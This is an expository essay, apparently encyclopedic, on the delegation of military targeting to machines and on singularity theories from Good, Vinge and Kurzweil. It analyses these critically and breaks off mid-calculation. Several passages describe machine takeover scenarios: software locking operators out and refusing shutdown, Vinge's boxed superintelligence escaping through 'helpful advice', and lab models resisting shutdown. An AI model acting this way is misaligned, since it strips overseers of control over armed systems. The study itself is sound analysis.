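# Loss of human control over machines in warfare, and the singularity

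## What it means for people to control a weapon

Loss of human control over machines in warfare is the prospect that armed forces will give machines one task after another until people no longer direct what happens in a war. Military writers have argued since at least 2001 that automation will lead to this. Futurists have a related but broader idea called the singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Critics of both ideas think commanders have good reasons to keep control and will do so. Much of the disagreement depends on what "control" means. A soldier can have very little say in what a weapon hits even with a finger on the button, and can be a hundred miles from a weapon that does exactly what she intended.

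### The steps of an attack

Somebody or something has to find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to strike it, strike, and then assess the result. The US armed forces divide the work slightly differently, into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These six words head an appendix to *ATP 3-60*, a U.S. Army targeting manual. "Fix" means establishing what the possible target is and where it is. "Target" covers choosing a weapon, checking the rules and getting approval. Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain.

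A machine can take over any of these steps without the others. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists tasks that weapons can do themselves: tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and homing in at the end. Delegation means giving a machine a task or decision that a person used to carry out, within limits people set, and it is older than modern computers. *In the Loop?*, by the political scientist Peter W. Singer (2009), describes the Norden bombsight of the Second World War. The bombsight did calculations too complex for the crew of a B-17 and worked out when to drop the bomb, but people still chose which town to bomb.

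Software can also automate the steps that come before the act. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. It automates much of the thinking that leads up to an attack and leaves people the act, or at least the approval, whereas the bombsight automated the act and left the choice to people. So it makes little sense to ask how automated an attack was without asking which steps the machine did.

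### In, on and out of the loop

Militaries describe a person's role in controlling a weapon by its place in a "loop", the cycle of seeing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can watch and intervene. A person out of the loop has no part after launch. If the operator faints, a weapon that needs her approval will not fire, but one that she only supervises will carry on.

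The Pentagon's own categories roughly match the distinction between a human in, on and out of the loop. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pairs "semi-autonomous" weapons with a human in the loop and "operator-supervised" ones with a human on it. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, says full autonomy corresponds to a human out of the loop.

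Officials use these phrases more loosely. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report of June 2026, a Defense Department official maintained that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs nobody after activation, so the official presumably meant only that a person switches the weapon on and is responsible for it. The loose usage matters because the practice may be about to change. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, quotes the new text, which describes an expected move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

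### A landmine, a missile and a drone

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The mechanism is plainest in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, movement, shape, weight or a radar signal, and when the readings fit a stored "target profile" the weapon applies force. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the particular target or the exact time and place, as the ICRC notes in a summary of the paper. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Nor does a supervisor change the category: the Pentagon definition that DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduced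 expressly takes in weapons that an operator can override. (The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update the directive that contains it.)

A landmine is the crudest example. Its target profile is a weight on a plate. The person who buries it chooses the place but not the victim or the time, and cannot call off the explosion. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The Pentagon excludes them from the directive, according to the list of exclusions in the catalogue of the standards publisher GlobalSpec.

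A homing missile, though technically advanced, is usually not classed as an autonomous weapon. The pilot chooses which aircraft to attack, and the missile steers itself to that aircraft. The ICRC says that "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous, even if nobody can call the missile back. The same applies to the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target and explodes. Just Security describes earlier versions that could keep chasing the target their operator had selected after the radio link failed. At UN talks in August 2026, some delegations worried that leaving out such "fire-and-forget" weapons would make the category of autonomous weapons too narrow, according to a UN transcript.

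A drone that picks its own target is mobile like a missile, and like a mine it hits something that nobody singled out. Ukrainian intelligence put the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, in this class. It can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, but *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) points out that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

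The hard cases fall between the missile and the drone. American rules let a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definitions do not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons addressed a similar phrase in September 2026. The chair distinguished a formation that the attackers themselves identified, which counts as a group that people chose, from a class of objects within which the system determines what to hit. That distinction settles the principle but does not help much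 in deciding whether the swarm may pursue the scattered tanks.

A weapon can be judged by what it can do or by how people use it. The UN group's wording, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and no intervention by its operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that "capable" could include sensors and software that merely might feed an autonomous weapon. American practice gives more weight to what a weapon is permitted to do. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each attack. The drone is therefore semi-autonomous in use, although it looks autonomous by capability, and new orders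 alone would change how it is classified without any change to the aircraft.

### The four modes of Aegis

The US Navy has had a weapon with such a switch, Aegis, since the 1980s. Aegis is a ship's air-defence system whose radar and computers run everything "from detection to kill" (U.S. Navy, *AEGIS Weapon System*, 2021) and can track more than 100 targets at once. Singer lists four modes for the system.

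| Mode | What the computer does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-Automatic | Helps the crew judge the threats | Judge, with the system, when to shoot and at what |
| Automatic Special | Works out how to carry out the crew's priorities | Set the priorities, for example bombers before fighters |
| Automatic | Runs the defence without the crew | Receive the data; override |
| Casualty | Does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit | Override |

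Singer describes each Aegis mode in a single line, so placing them on the loop scale takes some inference. Semi-Automatic seems to put the crew in the loop, while Automatic Special and Automatic put them on it. Casualty comes closest to leaving them out of the loop, but Singer says people can override Aegis in every mode.

Operators can also shape what the system does beforehand. One of its computers applies "tactical doctrine" to the radar picture, and Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* explains that this doctrine is in software the ship controls. Operators write rules that specify what the system should do if a contact meets certain conditions. Even in Automatic, the machine therefore carries out human instructions, but the people who wrote them had to guess what the ship would encounter.

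Singer calls the override "often beside the point". The cruiser USS Vincennes had its Aegis system in Semi-Automatic, the mode with the least autonomy, when its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### Authority and effective control

A crew with an override it will not use has formal authority but lacks effective control. Formal authority means being allowed to give the order and having to answer for it afterwards. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", and the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. Effective control means being able to understand, direct and stop what a machine does in time to change the outcome, and a commander with full formal authority may have very little of it.

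To control a weapon effectively, people need understanding, time, a means of intervening, and the willingness to use it. They can lack any one of these while having the rest.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that controlling a weapon requires understanding its surroundings as well as the weapon itself. If an operator knows a drone's software thoroughly but does not know that refugees have moved into the valley below, the operator does not control what happens there.

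To control a weapon, people need enough time to take in the situation, form a view and act on it. Grounded Curiosity suggests that designers may have to deliberately keep some systems at human speed. That is not always possible. C-RAM, a system the US Army used in Iraq and Afghanistan, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds without a human command, because they arrive too quickly for a person to give one. Any control people have over it must come earlier, when they choose where to put it and when to switch it on.

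The means to intervene can be as simple as an off switch and a working radio link. Singer observes that if a robot needs a remote operator's approval to fire, the enemy can stop it from firing by cutting the link, which gives officers a reason to let it fire without approval. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the UN expert group's December 2025 draft, called for weapons that people can deactivate in time or that destroy or disable themselves. It also asked states to make sure that a weapon cannot significantly rewrite its own mission.

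The last requirement is that the operator be willing to overrule the machine. An operator may understand the situation and have the time and means to intervene, but still go along with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, and the same draft told states to mitigate it as far as possible. The concern is greatest with decision-support systems, where a person approves every strike and so is always nominally in the loop. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, asked in a November 2026 report in Gulf News what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp the machine's.

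Limits that people set before launch may not make up for a lack of control afterwards. The ICRC reports that forces generally use today's autonomous weapons against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a human who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The UN draft listed limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks, but Grounded Curiosity argues that such earlier input cannot replace control in use. Turkey told the UN group that the group's text should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase. States still disagree about how much control the law requires, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States weakened the final version of the text.

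Limits set in advance surely give an officer some control over a weapon. An officer who confines an anti-ship weapon to an empty patch of sea for ten minutes, with one enemy ship in it, has directed the outcome fairly closely while staying out of the loop. If the same weapon searches a busy coast for a week, the officer's knowledge of the area becomes outdated and the limits provide much less control. So a label such as "out of the loop" is a poor measure of control unless the area and duration of the search are also given.

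### Handover and takeover

People could lose effective control in two ways. One is handover, in which they give it up through many acts of delegation, with no machine seeking power. For example, a navy that faces faster missiles every decade might move its ships from Semi-Automatic to Automatic, then cut the number of sailors on watch, then link the ships so that one computer assigns all the targets. Each change would be sensible, and an admiral would sign every order, but by the end nobody on board could follow an engagement, let alone stop it.

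Takeover means machines gaining or keeping power against the wishes of the people they are meant to serve. For example, software that coordinates a fleet of armed drones might block its operators' order to shut down, lock the operators out and keep the drones flying for its own ends.

Singer was concerned that the meaning of "in the loop" had long been changing while people handed more authority to machines. "The point is not that the Matrix or Cylons are taking over," he wrote, referring to the rebel machines of film and television.

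Evidence for handover is not necessarily evidence for takeover, or vice versa. A crew's trust in a wrong label on a screen is relevant to handover, but it gives no reason to think that computers seek power. If an AI model resists shutdown in a laboratory test, that is relevant to takeover, but it doesn't show whether any general would put such a model in charge of weapons. Handover might make takeover easier by giving machines access to more weapons, but anyone who argues this needs evidence that the machines would use them against their operators' wishes.

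## Where the idea of the singularity came from and what it means

Most accounts of a machine takeover draw on the idea of the singularity, but the earliest known use of the word in this sense does not mention intelligent machines. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, worked on early computers and chaired an American committee on intercontinental missiles. After he died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him in a memorial article, *John von Neumann*. They had discussed how technology was progressing ever faster and changing human life, and how this seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

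Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, without dating it or making clear who chose the word "singularity". He also writes that von Neumann correctly forecast most of the political events that led to the Second World War, but that after the war he thought another calamity, which never came, was extremely likely and almost immediate.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it grows towards infinity. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to this meaning. Ulam's sentence applies the word to history as a metaphor that isn't based on an equation.

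### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them "to take control" at some stage, according to a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) described how this could happen quickly. He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one. At that point there would be an "explosion", and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Good thought that this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

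Good spelled out the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, they could probably build one that matched a human baby, and with a little more, one that matched the baby Isaac Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than in any science before, which does not require anything to become infinite.

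Good also worried that several machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there to be only one in the end, under the control of the United Nations. He suggested that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government and added "Oracles of the world unite!", so he may have been half joking. But if the machines merged without asking their governments, that would be a takeover, even if everyone was better off.

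The best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and this would set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

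Later writers often drop that condition. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) and *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) both end the quotation just before it. The rest of the passage gives a reason to expect machines that can outthink people, but whether people would still be in charge of them depends on the machines being docile. Good favored building an ultraintelligent machine despite the danger, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

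His predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that someone would build the machine in 1978, and in the later paper he thought it more likely than not that this would happen before the end of the twentieth century.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, made "singularity" the usual name for what Good had described. He first used the word in a magazine article in 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that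 without it society would only have a glut of inventions it never properly absorbed.

He saw four routes to it:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, could do the same.
- The links between people and computers could become so close that the users counted as superhuman.
- Biologists could improve the human brain itself.

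The first three depend largely on improvements in hardware, which had been steady for decades. On that basis, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

Only the first route clearly leaves people out. Vinge had hoped that the routes that improve people would be safer, but he ended up unconvinced. A reader of his draft pointed out that these routes might create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

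He expected such sudden change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. If machines could try out possibilities much faster still, they would leave people about as far behind as animals are now.

Vinge then argued that nobody could prevent this. Each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. In this part of his argument, rivals hand more and more over to machines because none of them dares to stop.

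Vinge considered two ways to keep a superhuman machine from taking over and saw problems with both. The first was to confine it and let out only its answers. Vinge compared this to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines without such rules.

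Vinge's prison story is persuasive partly because a human reader would want to get out. It gives a good reason to doubt that slower minds could hold a machine that wanted to escape, but Vinge does not show that a machine would want to.

He thought the consequences could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also described how he might be wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally assumed, so a brain might have ten billion times the computing power of the hardware of the day. Then engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up".

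Vinge still took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. In the email discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked a very fast takeoff first among the possible outcomes. Second was a future without a singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

### Kurzweil on war and on merging with machines

In October 1993, seven months after Vinge's talk, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote about future warfare in *May the Smartest Machine Win* (Kurzweil, 1993), an article in a magazine for librarians. He took the Gulf War of 1991 as proof that computers now decided battles. He expected that within a few decades, missiles and pilotless aircraft would find their own targets from almost anywhere on Earth. Aircraft would no longer carry crews because a human body cannot survive the sharpest turns. When such weapons met, they would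 attack and defend within seconds or even milliseconds, and the side with the better electronics and software would win.

Machines would thus replace human reflexes and, eventually, human decisions "at least on a tactical level". Kurzweil imagined two societies letting their machines fight each other, preferably somewhere remote such as outer space, and then learning from them who had won. The losing side, with no defenders left, would have to submit. He still thought people would determine military success for about the next half century, because they would create the technology. Engineers, helped by librarians, would study the weaknesses of each generation of weapons to design the next.

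In the terms used for Aegis, the weapons Kurzweil describes leave people out of the loop during the fight. Any control they keep comes from designing the machines and deciding to go to war, and they hand over the rest. The only person he mentions seizing control is an enemy who breaks into the radio links of remote-controlled aircraft. He does not use the word "singularity", which military writers later borrowed for combat too fast for human thought.

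In his 2005 book, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He bases this prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress speeds up. He argues that when one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, reaches its limit, another replaces it and growth continues. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. If so, the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

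He cites von Neumann as a forerunner and interprets von Neumann's remark as describing exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Ulam had written only that progress was "ever accelerating", which could describe many different curves.

Like Good, Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves, but he differs from Good and Vinge in expecting people to merge with them. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects an AI that can do everything a human being can by 2029. By 2045 he expects this merger to have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold. The book describes microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels that would add machine thinking to biological thinking until the machine part predominated. Kurzweil writes that there will then be no distinction between human and machine, so on this view machines cannot take over from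 people.

Some people would rather stay as they are, and Kurzweil gives them a voice in an imaginary conversation between a woman from 2004 called Molly, a machine from 2048 called George, and some historical guests. When Charles Darwin remarks that machines will close the loop by designing their own successors, Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, answers that "humans would be out of the loop". Molly fears that the machines will "keep her happy and in the dark". George promises that she can understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to let herself be enhanced. Kurzweil expects the machines to look like devoted servants to people who refuse enhancement. Those people might live very well, but they would not understand the machines well enough to control them effectively and would depend entirely on the machines' goodwill.

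### Three meanings in one word

These writers differed in what they were predicting. Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and sorted most of the discussion into three groups: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superhuman intelligence. Many writers mix them, as Vinge did in his 1993 paper.

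| Author | Main meaning | What happens to human control |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, in Ulam's account | Accelerating change that leads to a break in history | Life as people know it ends; machines do not come into it |
| Good | Intelligence explosion | Depends on whether the machine is docile |
| Vinge | Intelligence explosion, and with it a limit to prediction | Human dominance probably ends |
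| Kurzweil | Accelerating change, later driven by machines that improve themselves | People merge with the machines |

Any one of the three could happen without the others. Technology could speed up for another century under the direction of scientists no cleverer than today's. Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg shows this with a simple model in which human intelligence stays level while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below. For a long time nobody pays much attention, because differences between very stupid machines are hard to notice. Then the machines pass through the fairly narrow range of human ability, and the change seems sudden even though they have improved at a constant rate.

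The limit to prediction is the vaguest of the three. In the 1998 discussion, Vinge reduced his case to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than any before. Neither claim includes a speed or a date. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been trying to define the idea precisely, complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

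People might still be able to foresee something of what follows the singularity. Writers on the subject often compare humans facing a superintelligence to insects facing humans. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the same discussion, pointed out that insects predict humans well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it often avoids being caught by keeping away from large animals. Kurzweil also thought that people could say something meaningful about life after the singularity, though he found it difficult. Even Vinge, who considered that future unknowable, predicted that the human era would end.

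Accelerating change can weaken human control by leaving people less time to understand what is happening and respond, but it does not imply that machines take over. It fits better with people handing control to machines. A limit to prediction implies even less about who is in control. Nobody in 1900 could have foreseen the internet, even though no machine was in charge then.

Of the meanings of "singularity", an intelligence explosion comes closest to a machine takeover, because it would produce machines able to outwit the people who tried to stop them. For a takeover to follow, the machines' aims would also have to conflict with what people want, and people would have to be unable to contain or correct the machines. Good hoped to prevent the conflict by giving machines the right aims. Vinge argued mainly that containment would fail. A person can believe in an intelligence explosion without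 expecting a takeover. Kurzweil, for example, expects the resulting minds to revere their human origins.

### How growth can reach infinity on paper

The mathematics behind these forecasts is short. Let I stand for the intelligence of the best machines, as if a single number could measure it, and let dI/dt be the speed at which I grows. Suppose that the machines do the work of improving themselves, and that a machine twice as intelligent makes twice as much progress in a year. Then

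dI/dt = cI

where c is a constant. The solution is I(t) = I₀eᶜᵗ, where I₀ is the intelligence at the start and e is about 2.718. This is exponential growth. It has a fixed doubling time and can become enormous, but on every date I is a finite number.

Now suppose that a machine twice as intelligent makes four times as much progress in a year, perhaps because it has better ideas and also tests them faster. Then

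dI/dt = cI²

To solve this, divide both sides by I² and add up the changes from the start to time t. The result is 1/I₀ − 1/I = ct, which rearranges to

I(t) = I₀/(1 − cI₀t)

The bottom of the fraction shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero when t = 1/(cI₀), and at that moment I is infinite.

With I₀ = 1 and c = 0.1 a year, the two curves start out at the same level and the same speed:

| Year | dI/dt = cI | dI/dt = cI² |
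|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

After five years the two curves would be hard to tell apart. The exponential curve always doubles every 6.9 years. The other curve first doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter, and so on. These times add up to ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a decade.

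### The dispute over the exponent

The two equations differ only in the power of I on the right-hand side. A general version is dI/dt = cIᵖ, where the exponent p measures how strongly intelligence feeds its own growth. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had been discussing the matter with Vinge and Kurzweil, showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, though the date moves later as the exponent falls towards 1. With the numbers in the table, an exponent of 2 gives ten years, 1.1 gives a hundred years and 1.01 gives a thousand.

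If the exponent is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With an exponent of one half and the same starting values, the first doubling takes about 8 years, the second about 12 and the third about 17. The machines keep improving themselves, but there is no explosion in Good's sense.

So Good's argument requires both that machines can design better machines and that each improvement makes the next one easier to reach, or at least no harder relative to the machine's new ability. If the easy improvements come first and the rest get harder faster than the machines get cleverer, the exponent is below 1. We can't tell from the algebra which of these is true of AI research. Vinge gave no equation, as Sandberg notes, and his description of minds creating better minds in ever shorter times would fit several different curves.

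Kurzweil offered equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. He first assumes that computing power grows in proportion to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then adds that the resources people devote to computing are themselves growing exponentially. The rate of growth therefore rises over time, which gives double exponential growth. This is much faster but still finite on every date. In one of Moravec's examples, both curves start at 1 with the same speed, and by the time the ordinary exponential has reached 20, the double exponential has reached nearly 200 million.

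Kurzweil knew that an exponent above 1 would give a true singularity, but he rejected that possibility. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thought that the historical data fitted a double exponential. Sandberg criticized the model for letting computing resources grow on a fixed schedule regardless of how knowledge grows, although knowledge presumably makes the economy richer and so pays for more computers. Once the equations include that feedback, they produce a true singularity again. Kurzweil's point about matter and energy is a good reason to think that growth must eventually slow, but it does not indicate when.

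The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put this feedback into a model that starts when machines become about as capable as human computer scientists. Money buys machine researchers, and the more researchers there are, human or machine, the faster the price of computing falls. Sandberg worked through a case in which computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first. If spending initially adds machine researchers fast enough to match the number of human ones in a year, the model reaches infinity in roughly four and a half years. If spending is a hundred times lower, it takes about 21 and a half years. If the model's assumptions hold, a country that spent much less to gain time would therefore gain less than it might expect.

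### Why nothing becomes infinite

A machine needs chips, electricity and time to carry out each step, and all of these are limited, so no physical quantity becomes infinite in a technological singularity. When an equation gives an infinite answer, it has left out something that becomes important near that point. Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, which also produce infinities but which physicists use with confidence away from those points.

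In a real example, several researchers found that the history of human population fitted a curve of the same shape as the cI² solution, with an infinite number of people on a particular date. A larger population has more inventors, and their inventions let the land support more people. The fit was good until about 1970, when the real population began to fall below the curve. One later version of the model removed the infinity by allowing for the limits of human reproduction. The original curve was useless for predicting what would happen on the date of the singularity.

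An equation that fails in this way can still describe a real danger, because people could lose control long before the limits take effect. In the table, the squared curve goes from 10 to 100 in under eleven months, while the exponential curve takes 23 years to grow tenfold. A government that needs a year to agree on new rules for its machines could keep up with the exponential curve. On the squared curve, its rules would be out of date before they came into force, even though every number would still be finite.

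## The argument that armed forces will delegate until control is lost

Rules can also fall behind machines that never become more intelligent. The military writers who first predicted a loss of control based their argument on the speed and number of weapons, and it hardly depended on how intelligent the weapons were.

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, made this prediction in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), an article in the Army War College's journal. He borrowed the phrase "human space" for the part of a battle that people can perceive with their own senses. For most of history, all fighting took place within human space, and even with gunpowder, soldiers still fought enemies they could see and hear. Then radar let crews shoot at green shapes on a screen, cruise missiles flew missions that had once needed pilots, and the Navy's Phalanx gun could find,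 track and fire at an incoming missile by itself.

Adams expected the rest of war to go the same way. In lines that Singer quotes, he predicted that weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" and make the battlefield too complex for people to direct. People would remain for a time as supervisors, in case the system broke down. Adams thought the technology was leading somewhere that people might not like and probably could not avoid.

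He wrote when hopes for military robots were high. In 2000 a US Senate committee had set goals of making a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned within fifteen. The armed forces met neither goal, which is a reason to distrust the timing of such forecasts, though they may still come true later.

A year earlier, in *The Real Military Revolution*, Adams (2000) had drawn a different conclusion from much the same problem. He imagined fighting in a city where every squad had its own ground and air robots, sending back dozens or hundreds of streams of information. Trying to combine all this and coordinate a response, even for a single platoon, might cause a disaster. Central command would be "someplace between difficult and impossible". His answer then was to let squads and individual soldiers decide for themselves.

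A general with too much to follow can delegate to a sergeant, which leaves the decision with a human being. For the decision to pass to a machine, there has to be a further problem, such as a shortage of sergeants, an enemy who has cut the sergeant's radio, or a sergeant who is as slow as the general. Singer's 2009 essay is largely about these further problems.

### Singer's exceptions

Singer wanted to explain how armed forces that sincerely meant to keep people in the loop might still take them out of it. Officers and officials kept telling him that a human would always be in the loop. Noah Shachtman, who edited *Wired* magazine's military coverage, compared this assurance to the line that brainwashed soldiers repeat in the film *The Manchurian Candidate*. Meanwhile, the United States, which had invaded Iraq in 2003 with a handful of drones and no ground robots, had more than 5,300 drones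 and roughly 12,000 ground robots six years later.

Robots reduce staffing costs only if one person can manage several of them, so the US Army planned to have two soldiers supervise a team of ten ground robots, which would still need permission to fire. But operators who handled two drones at once instead of one performed about 50% worse on average, and a NATO study called the goal of one operator for several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". An army could give each operator fewer robots, but it would then lose the savings. Singer expects it to let the robots do more on their own instead.

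An enemy can also jam the link between a robot and its operator. Officers told Singer that they disliked taking people out of the loop but wanted a backup for a robot that was "fighting blind". This exception can be broad, because it applies whenever the link is down and the enemy has considerable influence over how often that happens.

Some attacks also leave no time to ask anybody. A soldier can override C-RAM, the gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, but may have as little as half a second to decide and act, according to Ben Austen's 2011 Popular Science article *The Terminator Scenario*. Few people object to a machine that shoots at a mortar round. By 2009, though, several companies were selling robots that could locate a sniper from his shot and automatically point a laser at him. One American officer observed that such a machine could just as well use a bullet. Singer adds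 that the sniper might get away while a human decided whether to shoot back.

Letting a machine shoot back is also easier to accept than letting it shoot first. Shachtman observed that people feel differently "about the counterpunch than the punch", presumably because the target has already shown hostile intent. Gordon Johnson of the US military's Joint Forces Command liked the prospect because anyone who fired on American troops would probably be dead before he could drop the weapon and run. In 2006 a Defense Department study group suggested another exception, which would let armed robots destroy enemy weapons but not suspected fighters. A robot could shoot at a jeep but not at the people in it, although shooting at the jeep could kill them too.

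Finally, John Tirpak, the editor of *Air Force Magazine*, expected people to trust the machines once they had a record of finding the right targets. Each exception that goes well then becomes a reason to allow another. Singer found signs that the services were already moving toward autonomy. A 2005 Joint Forces Command report, subtitled "Taking the Human Out of the Loop", suggested that autonomous robots would be normal on the battlefield within 20 years. By 2007 the Army had asked for proposals for a system that could fight without human intervention.

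Some of his evidence is weaker than the rest. He cites Army research from 2004 which found that armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response did much better than robots that had to call for fire from elsewhere. But the robots that called for fire were unarmed, so the result shows that having a gun on the spot helps, but not how much of the benefit would remain if a person had to approve each shot.

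It is also weak reasoning to infer from one success that the next will follow. A good record against mortar rounds is little evidence that a machine can handle snipers. Hardly anything harmless looks like a mortar round on radar, whereas a shot in a city may come from an ally or a frightened shopkeeper. Even in the easier task, a C-RAM in Iraq once misidentified an American helicopter as a rocket and targeted it, and nobody could tell Austen why it didn't fire. However, Singer is predicting what officers will do, and officers can trust a machine that has not proved reliable. That trust would speed up delegation just as much as if it were deserved. Wendell Wallach, who chaired a technology and ethics group at Yale, told Austen that machines are often credited with abilities they lack, frequently by the contractors selling them, and end up being used in situations where they don't belong.

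### Ten drones and one operator

To illustrate the staffing problem, suppose an operator supervises ten drones, each drone needs a firing decision every two minutes, and a person takes 30 seconds to make one properly. The operator can make only four of the ten decisions needed in each two-minute round. The machines must make the other six, or six drones must pass up their shots.

More generally, let n be the number of drones, d the time a person needs for each decision, and T the time between one drone's decisions. Then

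operators needed = n × d / T

With the numbers above this gives 10 × 30 / 120 = 2.5, so three people could do the job. An army could also change one of the other quantities:

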